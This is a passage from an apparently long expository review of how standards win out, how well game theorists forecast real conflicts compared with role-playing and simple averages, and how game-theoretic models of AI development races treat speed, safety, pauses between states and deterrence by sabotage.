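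Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence was poor. They argued that Dvorak was probably involved in the Navy study, and that the study had not treated the two groups of typists alike. In a government test in 1956, retrained typists needed about 100 hours of practice to regain their old speed on the new layout, and then improved less than QWERTY typists who received extra training. Dvorak's supporters distrust that test too. Later studies of hand movements found that Dvorak's layout had an advantage of only a few per cent.

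Their economic argument is stronger than any of these tests. If retraining paid for itself in ten days, a large employer could have retrained its typists and kept the profit without waiting for anyone else to switch. Few did, which suggests the gain was small. The argument is weaker for a single typist, who would have needed an employer with the right machine.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis reserve the term for cases in which a better choice was known and worth its cost at the time. By that standard, a keyboard layout that later proves slightly inferior isn't a market failure. They make a similar point about video recorders. IIASA, the research institute that published the 1983 paper, describes Betamax as technologically better. But the first Betamax tapes held only one hour, while VHS tapes held two, enough for most films. Many buyers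 may have preferred the longer recording time to a slightly better picture.

So neither example shows a harmful mistake. The adoption model proves only that markets can lock in an inferior technology, not that they often do, so the examples don't refute it. A standard can also win by accident without doing much harm. Some old clocks, including one from 1433 in Florence cathedral, ran anticlockwise, and the loss of that convention doesn't seem to have hurt anyone.

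### Charging plugs for electric cars

For about a decade, North America had two main plugs for fast-charging electric cars. Tesla used its own, and most other carmakers used the Combined Charging System (CCS). In November 2022 Tesla published its design and invited others to use it as the North American Charging Standard. By Tesla's count, cars with its plug outnumbered CCS cars by two to one, and its network had 60 per cent more fast-charging posts than all the CCS networks together.

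Ford announced on 25 May 2023 that it would switch to Tesla's plug, and General Motors followed two weeks later. By February 2024, when Stellantis joined them, nearly every large carmaker in the American market had promised to do the same. By then the engineering body SAE had also made the design an independent standard.

The models would have predicted much of this. Once the design was open, drivers of any brand could benefit from the same charging posts, so a modeller would have expected the market to tip to one standard, with Tesla's the favourite because of its larger network. Carmakers also followed Ford quickly, which fits Farrell and Saloner's account of a market in which one firm commits and others join it.

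In 2022 the case for CCS also seemed reasonable. Almost every carmaker except Tesla used it, and the federal programme that subsidised charging stations required it. Someone who gave more weight to those commitments than to the cars already on the road could have used the same model to predict that CCS would win. In Europe, where the law required public fast chargers to offer a version of CCS, Tesla adopted that version for the Model 3 in 2019.

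Tesla's decision to open its design also fits poorly with the simple version of Katz and Shapiro's model, in which the firm with the larger network resists compatibility. Tesla resisted it for ten years and then stopped. One likely reason is that drivers of other brands pay to use its chargers, which works like the payment from firm 2 to firm 1 in the earlier example. Federal subsidies for chargers open to all brands were probably another. A modeller who knew about both could have explained the decision but would have struggled to predict when Tesla would make it.

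A forecaster with no model who bet on the standard with more users would also have picked Tesla's plug in 2022, but in 1977 would have picked Betamax, which lost to VHS.

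## How game theorists' forecasts compared with other methods

In a forecasting contest, modellers can't choose a game to fit a known outcome, and several methods can be compared on the same cases. Green (2002) ran such a contest for game theory, reported in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*. He also wrote to game theorists at 474 addresses asking for evidence that the theory could predict decisions in real conflicts, and received nothing substantial.

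### Eight conflicts and a list of outcomes

Green began with six real conflicts between small numbers of people with much at stake. They included a Dutch artists' union seeking money from the government, American football players demanding a share of revenue, and nurses on strike over pay. Four came from earlier experiments by J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School. Green wanted varied cases that participants would not recognise, and he disguised most of them. He neither sought nor avoided situations that resembled textbook games.

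Forecasters read a description of the conflict and of each party's role, then picked the most likely decision from a list of three to six. A forecast was correct if it matched what had happened. Green emailed 558 game theorists, and 21 made 99 forecasts, spending nearly 40 minutes on each. Another 290 people, mostly students, used their own judgement. A further 933, also mostly students, each took a role and acted out the conflict in groups, and each group's decision counted as its forecast.

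The game theorists were right 37 per cent of the time, the unaided students 28 per cent and the role-players 64 per cent. But the game theorists' lead over the students came from a single case, in which a drug company's board had to decide what to do about a harmful product. The game theorists predicted that decision correctly 84 per cent of the time. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, excluded the case because nobody in it represented the consumers, so the conflict involved no interaction. On the other five cases, the game theorists were right 28 per cent of the time, the same as picking at random, compared with 27 per cent for the students and 61 per cent for the role-players.

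Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, added three conflicts to the five, choosing types that game theorists had themselves tried to predict. He also recoded some earlier answers. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts:

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided students | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
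| Artists and government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker and supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel company investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria over river water, 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' strike | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

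The role-players beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts, which would happen about once in 256 tries if the two methods were equally good. When Green took each group's most popular answer as its forecast, the role-players were right in seven conflicts and the game theorists in three. Green and Armstrong had asked 77 people with an interest in conflict how accurate they expected each method to be, and the median answers favoured the game theorists, at 50 per cent against 40 per cent for the role-players.

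Conflict experts who relied on their own judgement did no better than the game theorists. They did better when they used structured analogies, forecasting correctly 45 per cent of the time. In this method, experts list similar past conflicts, rate how similar each one is, and derive a forecast from how those conflicts ended.

### Were the game theorists using game theory?

Green asked each game theorist how they had reached their forecasts. Five economics students then rated the answers from 0 to 10 for signs that the person had applied game theory, giving an average of 2.2. Forecasts whose explanations showed more knowledge of the theory were right 48 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for the rest, but the gap could easily be chance. Green argued that the participants knew he was testing game theory, so those who didn't apply it must have thought it unhelpful or too much trouble.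 By 2005 he conceded that he had no evidence of anyone building a formal model, and that he had tested game theorists' knowledge rather than the theory itself.

That concession limits the result a good deal. The participants were unpaid, and building a model takes longer than 40 minutes. But more time might not have solved the main difficulty: a model needs payoffs, and the descriptions did not include them. One game theorist declined to take part for this reason. An adviser in a real dispute has the same problem. Effort and experience did not help much within the study either. In the first six conflicts, game theorists with more than ten years' experience were right 33 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for those with under five years.

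Eight conflicts are also a small sample, and Green could not show that they were representative. He checked whether he had picked cases that were unusually hard for game theorists. Role-playing's error rate was 49 per cent lower than theirs in the four conflicts they found easiest and 45 per cent lower in the four they found hardest, so its advantage did not depend on difficulty. But the game theorists' scores varied widely, from none right out of seven on the takeover to six out of eight on the water dispute, and a different set of cases could have moved their average well above or below the students' average.

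Some game theorists objected to the forecasting task itself. One wrote that you can learn interesting things about a situation by recognising it as a game of Chicken, but not what real players will do. The economist Herbert Gintis told Green that predicting individual conflicts is "not what game theory is good at". Robert Wilson of Stanford, a leading theorist of auctions, said in 2002 that the theory does not offer "any specific answers to any specific situation". But Avinash Dixit and Susan Skeath write in their textbook that readers can use game theory to foresee what actions people will take. Green's results count against that claim for individual conflicts, but he didn't test directional predictions, such as whether a larger strike fund would make a strike longer.

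Armstrong thought that the design, if anything, favoured game theory. The game theorists had volunteered, could choose which conflicts to forecast and expected to see their names in print, while many of the students took part because they were in class that day. Armstrong was not a neutral judge, since he had recommended role-playing for years and had supplied much of the data. But his point about volunteers is reasonable, and it makes the game theorists' failure to beat the students harder to excuse.

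### Bueno de Mesquita's forecasting model

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, has published forecasts from a formal model since the 1980s. As Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, explains, experts on an issue first place each actor on a scale of possible outcomes. They also estimate the actor's influence and its interest, meaning how high a priority the issue is. Suppose three actors are arguing over a pay rise, on a scale from 0 (none) to 100 (everything the union wants):

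| Actor | Position | Influence | Interest | Influence × interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | 20 | 100 | 0.3 | 30 |
| Union | 80 | 50 | 0.9 | 45 |
| Governing party | 40 | 50 | 0.5 | 25 |

The simplest forecast is the average position, weighted by the last column:

(30 × 20 + 45 × 80 + 25 × 40)/100 = 52

The union has half the ministry's influence but cares three times as much, so it counts for more.

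Bueno de Mesquita's model then calculates whether each actor would challenge each of the others. If the ministry challenges the union, every actor backs the side it is closer to. Its support equals its weight times the difference between its distances from the two positions. The ministry and the union are 60 points apart, so the ministry adds 30 × 60 = 1,800 to its own side and the union adds 45 × 60 = 2,700 to the other. The party is 20 points from the ministry and 40 from the union, so it adds 25 × (40 − 20) = 500 to the ministry's side. The ministry's chance of winning is its side's share of the total support, which is 2,300/5,000, or 46 per cent.

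The model treats the union's interest, 0.9, as the probability that it resists. If winning is worth 1 to the ministry and losing 0, a challenge is worth 0.9 × 0.46 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.51, and the ministry challenges the union if that is more than leaving it alone is worth. A computer repeats this calculation for every pair of actors, moves their positions and starts again. The newer version adds a number for how firmly each actor sticks to its position, and makes actors unsure whether their rivals would fight back. It stops according to rules that Bueno de Mesquita himself calls arbitrary, so its forecasts do not come from game theory alone.

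Bueno de Mesquita's model is famous for being right about 90 per cent of the time. That figure comes from Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst who evaluated it on the agency's questions, and Bueno de Mesquita puts the number of cases at more than 1,700. Feder told the Hoover Institution that the CIA had made the forecasts before the events. He compared the model with the analysts who supplied its inputs, and they also got the direction right about 90 per cent of the time. But the model was more precise. By Feder's count, it was exactly right in about 60 per cent of cases, twice as often as the analysts. Bueno de Mesquita grants that what 90 per cent means "is not as clear as I would like", since most of the evaluations don't explain how accuracy was measured.

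Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring experts' political forecasts, was impressed by the record but questioned the baseline. He wrote that a 90 per cent hit rate is no achievement for predicting that it won't rain in Phoenix, and that averaging several experts' forecasts usually beats the individual experts. His own research suggested that experts are a weak benchmark. According to *Long range subjective probability* (2016), it found that specialists had trouble beating simple extrapolation on matters such as changes of leader and policy.

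Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Judging Judgment*, replied by listing the questions, which included who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran and whether the Soviet coup would fail. Those questions were not easy, but the list does not show how often a plain average of the same inputs would have been right.

He also compared the newer model with a rule that predicts no change. Using only data from 1980, the model predicted how democratic about 100 countries would be in each year to 2008. The no-change rule was more accurate in the 1980s, but the model was more accurate after 1990. However, he ran this test when the outcomes were already known, and many countries became more democratic around 1990, so a cruder rule predicting a general drift towards democracy might also have beaten the no-change rule. His forecast that the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen would fail is better evidence of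 foresight, though only a single case, because he made it beforehand and against the prevailing view.

### Simple averages in the European Union

Research on the European Union provided the missing comparison with averages. *Decision-Making Models, Rigor and New Puzzles* notes that tests comparing the accuracy of rival models are "exceptionally rare in political science". In the EU test, a group of scholars applied many models to the same 66 legislative proposals, which contained 162 disputed issues, using estimates of every government's and institution's position on each issue and interest in it.

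Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén (2006), in *Evidence with insight*, report that the weighted average predicted best. Models built on the formal voting rules did worst, and Bueno de Mesquita's older model did only a little better. *Testing models of legislative decision making with measurement error* (2014) found that errors in the data were unlikely to explain why the voting-rule models did poorly. Schneider and his co-authors think that EU governments try to satisfy everyone even when a majority could impose its will, because each expects to need the others later. Governments therefore rarely make the kind of threats that Bueno de Mesquita's model is about.

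The average has a basis in game theory too. Suppose each actor's loss grows with the square of its distance from the outcome, and the group picks the outcome *x* that minimises the total loss, with each actor's loss multiplied by its weight *w* (influence times interest):

minimise Σ wᵢ(x − xᵢ)²

The solution is the weighted average, Σwᵢxᵢ/Σwᵢ. Christopher Achen, a scholar in the project, showed that this approximates the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for how negotiators divide the gains from agreement. Calculating the average doesn't require knowing this result.

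Bueno de Mesquita later ran his newer model on the same data. The table gives the average error in points on a scale of 100, with all actors given equal influence:

| Issues | Newer model | Older model | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 162 | 22.8 | 30.2 | 22.5 |
| 37 with no existing policy to fall back on | 16.9 | 29.4 | 19.4 |
| 9 others, with data on actors' firmness | 8.9 | 21.5 | 11.8 |

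Bueno de Mesquita argues that the newer model predicts best where bargaining is most competitive and the data are complete. He may be right, but he knew the outcomes when he divided up the issues, and with only nine cases a three-point gap could easily be due to chance. Across all 162 issues, a far more complicated model did no better than the average. *Bargaining power in the European Union* (Schneider, Finke and Bailer, 2010) found that a simpler game-theoretic method performed best, a version of the Nash bargaining solution that allows for each actor's interest. Bueno de Mesquita gives its average error on the 162 issues as 19.5.

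### Why auctions are easier to predict

Game theory has a much better record in auctions. The US government sells the right to drill for oil in the Gulf of Mexico by sealed bids. In 1988 the economists Kenneth Hendricks and Robert Porter examined the sales of tracts next to known deposits from 1959 to 1969. A company that already had wells on a neighboring tract knew more about the tract for sale than an outsider did.

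Suppose a tract is worth anything from 0 to $100 million, with every value equally likely. A neighbour knows the value and one outsider does not. In equilibrium the neighbour bids half the value and the outsider picks a bid at random between 0 and 50. If the tract is worth 60, a neighbour that bids *b* wins with probability b/50 and expects

(60 − b) × b/50

which is highest when *b* is 30. An outsider that bids 30 wins only if the neighbour bid less, which means that the tract is worth less than 60, or 30 on average. It therefore breaks even, and the same is true of any other bid up to 50. An outsider that valued every tract at the overall average of 50 would expect a profit of 20 and be disappointed. Economists call this the winner's curse.

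The theory predicts that neighbours make money and outsiders roughly break even. With a minimum price, outsiders should also lose money on tracts that no neighbour bids on, because neighbours avoid the bad ones. Hendricks and Porter found all three patterns. Wilson, who doubted that game theory could answer specific questions, had published a model of this kind in 1967, so they had not invented the game to fit the results.

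An auction's rules are fixed and public, so the modeller doesn't have to guess who moves when or what each side can do. The stakes are in money, and later production shows roughly what each tract was worth, whereas there is no comparable measure of how much Khrushchev valued keeping missiles in Cuba. The government also sold many tracts to much the same companies and recorded the losing bids, so researchers could average out luck and companies could learn from their mistakes.

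Game theorists can forecast poorly even when a few familiar rivals deal with each other repeatedly. A study that Green cites, on the pricing of large turbine generators, suggested that game theory forecasts best under those conditions. Three of his first six conflicts met them, yet the game theorists were right only 34 per cent of the time, against 30 per cent for chance. Those disputes had no fixed procedure and no agreed measure of what each side stood to gain.

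The success in auctions also differs from the kind Green was looking for. The theory predicted average profits over many sales, not who would win a particular tract. Even those averages may have depended on the bidders' experience. In 1971 three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield argued that the industry had been overpaying for leases in the Gulf because of the winner's curse, and inexperienced bidders in laboratory versions of such auctions regularly lose money. Oil companies that overpay can learn to bid lower at the next sale, but few leaders have been through more than one nuclear crisis.

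## How AI race models work and what they predict

Most models of AI races extend the patent-race models by adding a disaster that harms the losers as well as the winner. Unlike an oil auction, an AI race has no fixed rules and no record of past rounds, so the numbers below mostly illustrate how the models work.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), released at the University of Oxford and published in a journal in 2016, introduced the model that most later work starts from. (Stuart Armstrong is not the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong.) In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score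 wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when it is 1, the team finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s − (1 − e)s = es, so the team gains εes/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now less likely to work, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

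es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. With *μ* and *e* both 1, the risk is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own AI unsafe. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk is zero for two teams and 60 per cent for five.

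Knowledge usually raises the risk. For two teams with *μ* at 2 and *e* at 1, the risk is zero if they know nothing, 33 per cent if each knows its own capability and 42 per cent if each knows both teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes fewer safety precautions, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. But with *μ* at 1 and *e* at 0.5, the three figures are 0, 56 and 42 per cent, so teams that know their own capability are safer if they also know their rival's.

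In this model the most capable team always wins once teams know their own strength. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Two states compete, and if their scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(mk₁)/(e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. When *m* is zero the winner is random, and when it is very high the state with the higher score almost always wins. States that learn each other's capability may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the relaxing effect is stronger unless a lead is highly decisive. In their main example, cutting corners becomes the stronger effect at an *m* of about 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning.

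They illustrate this with historical cases that fit the model less well than they suggest. Their example of a dangerous race between states that are far apart and can't see each other is the missile race of the 1950s, when the United States thought it was well behind. The model assumes that states have correct beliefs about the odds, but the United States was wrong about who was ahead.

### How many competitors, and how large a prize

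*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. (Ethan Bueno de Mesquita is not the forecaster Bruce Bueno de Mesquita.) In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms shift resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

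Extra computing power always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk reverses at the critical number of firms. Below that number, firms may spend enough of the extra resources on safety to make AGI less dangerous, so limiting computing power could increase the risk.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has put numbers on a similar race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, follows three laboratories from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Slowing down gives safety research more time. A laboratory accepts another month's delay if this lowers the total hazard by at least

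Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* the monthly discount rate, κ the value of a month's head start in the contest, and π the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. With *N* at 3, *r* at 0.25 per cent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the hurdle is about 8.3 per cent. A rule that binds all three laboratories has a hurdle of only 0.25 per cent, because nobody gains on anyone else and the industry counts the whole hazard.

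| Case | Length | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories race | 28 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories race | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories race | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that three laboratories would race at that speed. The model therefore shows how much a common rule could help if the scenario is right, not that racing is this dangerous. Even that result depends on safety research continuing to produce results during years of delay.

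Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect that if one firm slows down alone, its rivals will slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown this way only if the prize is large compared with what every surviving laboratory keeps. If the prize is comparatively small, they speed up.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competing firms may release AI too early in order to be first, or hold it back too long in order to learn from a rival's mistakes. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), successful behaviour spreads among developers, who do not calculate an equilibrium. If the prize is near and careless developers work 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, carelessness spreads against everyone's interest when its risk of disaster is between 33 and 78 per cent. It spreads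 less when a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. But a disaster in this model harms only those who took the risk, which makes caution more attractive than in the other models.

### Racing and pacing

Teams in the Armstrong model choose their safety level once, so none can reward another's restraint. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can observe and respond to each other. Drew Fudenberg also worked on the patent-race models of 1983. The 2026 paper followed calls for slower development by the heads of AI companies in September of that year.

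Two firms each choose a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Neither firm is in danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. While that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard rate λ, the probability per year of a disaster given that none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pacing means advancing along the threshold at speed *g*.

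Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits at rate α, and each unit of its rival's lowers them at rate β, which is smaller. If both race, profits grow by α − β a year, and if both pace, by g(α − β). Suppose that the hazard is the same at any height above the threshold, and that firms discount the future at rate *r*. Starting level on the threshold, each firm values the two outcomes, per unit of current profit, at

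both pace: 1/(r − g(α − β))

both race: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth at least as much when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

With *g* at 0.5 and α − β at 0.04, that is 2 per cent a year.

This compares two joint outcomes, but each firm controls only its own speed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both sides also prefer joint restraint to joint defection, yet joint restraint is not an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh therefore had to prove separately that neither firm would gain by racing while the other paced. The same 2 per cent is enough, because the rival sees the change and responds at once, so a firm that starts racing gets no more than it would from a joint race. Below 2 per cent, each firm can do better by racing than it would under joint pacing, whatever the other does.

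Even above 2 per cent, nothing guarantees that the firms will pace, because racing can remain an equilibrium too. A firm that slows down together with its rival gives up α on each unit of capability but is spared β. If the rival never slows down, the firm gives up α and is spared nothing. Racing therefore stays an equilibrium until λ exceeds (1 − g)α. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, that is 5 per cent a year:

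| Yearly hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | Yes | No |
| 2% to 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 5% | No | Yes |

In the middle range, the firms are in something like a Stag Hunt. Faster safety research helps by lowering the limits, which fall to 0.8 per cent and 2 per cent if *g* rises to 0.8. But if capability is already far above the threshold, the leader may keep racing even in the pacing equilibrium, because safety would take too long to catch up.

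The model can describe a firm's choice only if the firm's managers roughly agree on the values of λ, *g*, α and β, which nobody has measured. The model also assumes that a disaster costs a firm only its profits. Managers who care about the other consequences would pace at a lower hazard.

### A pause between the United States and China

Several models ask whether two states would agree to stop short of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if a racing state wins and none if a pausing state does. Winning safely is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs both states *C*. Suppose that two equal states get nothing from losing, and that a state that races alone wins 80 per cent of the time. One state's payoffs are then:

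| | It pauses | It races |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival pauses** | 0.5 | 0.68 − 0.12C |
| **Rival races** | 0.2 − 0.12C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If *C* is below 1.5, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and between 1.5 and 7.5 it is a Stag Hunt. Above 7.5, each state pauses even if the other races. Roussel and colleagues also find that when one state is ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it.

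At RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a similar result in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They find that cooperation becomes more stable once governments think the downsides of hurrying outweigh the advantage of being first, though governments may still race. Root (2026) also finds, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, that risks that build up over time could make cooperation possible.

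Tan (2026) concludes the opposite in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. A catastrophe would hit both sides whoever caused it, so the harm reduces the payoffs from racing and from waiting equally and cancels out when states compare them. A worse catastrophe therefore deters neither side and only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", where states deploy AI even though they expect a net loss.

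In the table, pausing while the rival races cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15 to 12 per cent, because the careful state might still win, so a large enough *C* makes pausing worthwhile. If the rival were certain to win against a state that paused, the risk would be 15 per cent either way and *C* would cancel out. Tan's argument is therefore correct for a state whose restraint can't affect the danger, but less convincing for a clear leader, whose own work creates most of the danger and whose rivals might pause in response. Tan also assumes that the race is already under way and that the other side will keep accelerating, which rules out much of what a treaty is meant to change.

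Roussel and colleagues argue that *C* is rising, citing open letters by researchers and opinion polls. These are evidence of what researchers and voters think, but their model depends on the two governments' estimates of *C*, which could be very different.

An agreement also has to deter cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. At the start of a pause, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch up, because it could copy less from a leader that had stopped. If both countries keep adding chips during the pause, the catch-up time shrinks, and after 24 months it is 5.7 months. The shorter the catch-up time, the more monitoring is needed to deter cheating. In the paper's example, monitoring becomes too expensive 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months.

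Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, which on these numbers would need much cheaper monitoring, slower growth in computing power or both. The numbers come from an invented example, but the direction of the effect is plausible. It differs from most Cold War arms control, where a frozen arsenal did not become easier to overtake each month. Gan counts only the financial cost of monitoring and leaves out the additional danger that inspectors learn how to attack, which Coe and Vaynman think makes arms control rare.

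### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposes another source of restraint, the threat of sabotage. They expect a state that sees a rival about to gain control of a decisive AI to sabotage the project. The state could begin with spying and covert interference in training, then move on to cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centres. If every state foresees this, none tries to gain such control. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and recommend that states make it more stable by agreeing what would provoke an attack, building data centres far from cities and allowing some inspection.

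A simple calculation shows how the proposal, which is not a formal model, differs from nuclear deterrence. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to a state and trying costs 10. If sabotage stops the project with probability *p*, trying is worth 100(1 − p) − 10, which is positive until *p* reaches 90 per cent. In the earlier nuclear example, a 1 per cent chance of retaliation was enough to deter an attack. Retaliation destroys the attacker's cities, whereas sabotage mainly stops the state from winning. If sabotage also destroyed data centres worth 40, *p* would still have to be about 64 per cent to deter the state.

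Sabotage can be that reliable only if the attacker notices the project in time. Satellites can detect a large data centre but not a better algorithm, and a state that expects an attack has strong reasons to hide its computers, scatter them or put them underground. Even a successful attack might delay the project by only a few months.

A state considering sabotage must act before any harm has occurred, on an uncertain judgement of how close its rival is, and bombing a nuclear power's territory could start the war it wants to avoid. A cautious government might not act, and a nervous one might attack an ordinary commercial project. Supporters can fairly answer that a state that expects to be permanently dominated would accept considerable risk, and that covert sabotage is less likely to escalate than bombing. This makes the milder threats more believable, but a well-protected project could also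 survive them most easily.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) put international cooperation first among the alternatives to racing and add only "perhaps carefully crafted deterrence measures". As Gan notes, they also recognise that technical advances can make deterrence temporary.

### Does transparency between rivals help?

The models' predictions conflict partly because "transparency" means different things in them. Armstrong and Emery-Xu ask what happens when rivals know each other's strength before choosing how careful to be, while Fudenberg and Koh ask how soon a firm can see that its rival has sped up.

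In one version of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm's new models stay hidden until it deploys them, so a firm that breaks a joint pace gains a lead before anyone can respond. With the values used above and a discount rate of 10 per cent, firms can sustain pacing at a hazard of 3 per cent if models stay hidden for no more than about 4.8 years. At a hazard of 2.1 per cent, the limit is about five months. Letting outside evaluators inspect unreleased models would therefore matter most when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile.

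*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot restart once they have stopped. If each firm gets only very unreliable news about the other, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If the news is precise, both eventually stop, though each would prefer to stop second. Even with precise news, firms that have too little trust in each other's rationality race to disaster in every equilibrium.

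Separating the two kinds of transparency does not fully remove the conflict, because the same inspection usually provides both. An evaluator who confirms that a laboratory has not sped up will often reveal how close it is to its rivals. That information helps firms that can respond to each other over time, but may harm firms about to make a final decision on safety. Gan's work on prizes includes a more extreme case where laboratories publish every finding immediately, so none can get ahead and all slow to the pace of a common rule. Real publication would slow laboratories much less, because it comes late, leaves things out and reaches foreign rivals.

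### Predictions that could be tested

The table lists what the models predict when one condition changes. Nobody has measured the quantities in the last column.

| Change | Prediction | Disagreement or exception | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coming first brings a smaller advantage | Less racing | None among these models | How large the advantage is |
| More competitors | More risk (Armstrong and colleagues; Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues; Gan) | Firms may wait to learn from rivals (Choi and colleagues) | How much one firm learns from another's failure |
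| Rivals learn each other's strength | More risk when enmity is high (Armstrong and colleagues) | Less risk than if each knows only its own, unless a lead is decisive (Emery-Xu and colleagues) | How decisive a small lead is |
| Rivals see each other speed up sooner | Restraint is easier (Fudenberg and Koh) | Too little trust can still lead to disaster (Fudenberg and Koh) | The hazard, the delay and the level of trust |
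| Catastrophe looks worse | More restraint (Roussel and colleagues; Abraham and colleagues) | No more restraint (Tan) | How far one side's restraint lowers the danger |
| One firm commits to going slower | Rivals slow down (UChicago News) | Rivals may speed up (Gan) | The prize compared with what the losers keep |
| Safety research improves | Pacing is easier (Fudenberg and Koh) | Laboratories race faster and lose part of the benefit (Gan) | The yearly hazard and how much safety research lowers it |
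| Each firm gets more computing power | AGI comes sooner (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues) | The risk can rise or fall | The critical number of firms |
| Chips accumulate during a pause | The agreement gets harder to keep (Gan) | None among these models | The cost of monitoring and the time needed to catch up |

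## Tests of the claim that racing lowers care

In most AI race models, an actor that fears losing takes fewer precautions. If competition generally has this effect, it should also appear in other races. Economists have looked for it among biologists racing to publish, and two researchers have tested a simplified AI race on pairs of volunteers playing for money.

### Biologists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which other scientists use to understand diseases and design drugs. The first team to publish a protein's shape gets most of the credit. A team that works longer gets a more accurate result, but another team may publish first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, modelled this choice between speed and accuracy and tested the model on 20,434 proteins whose shapes nobody had published before.

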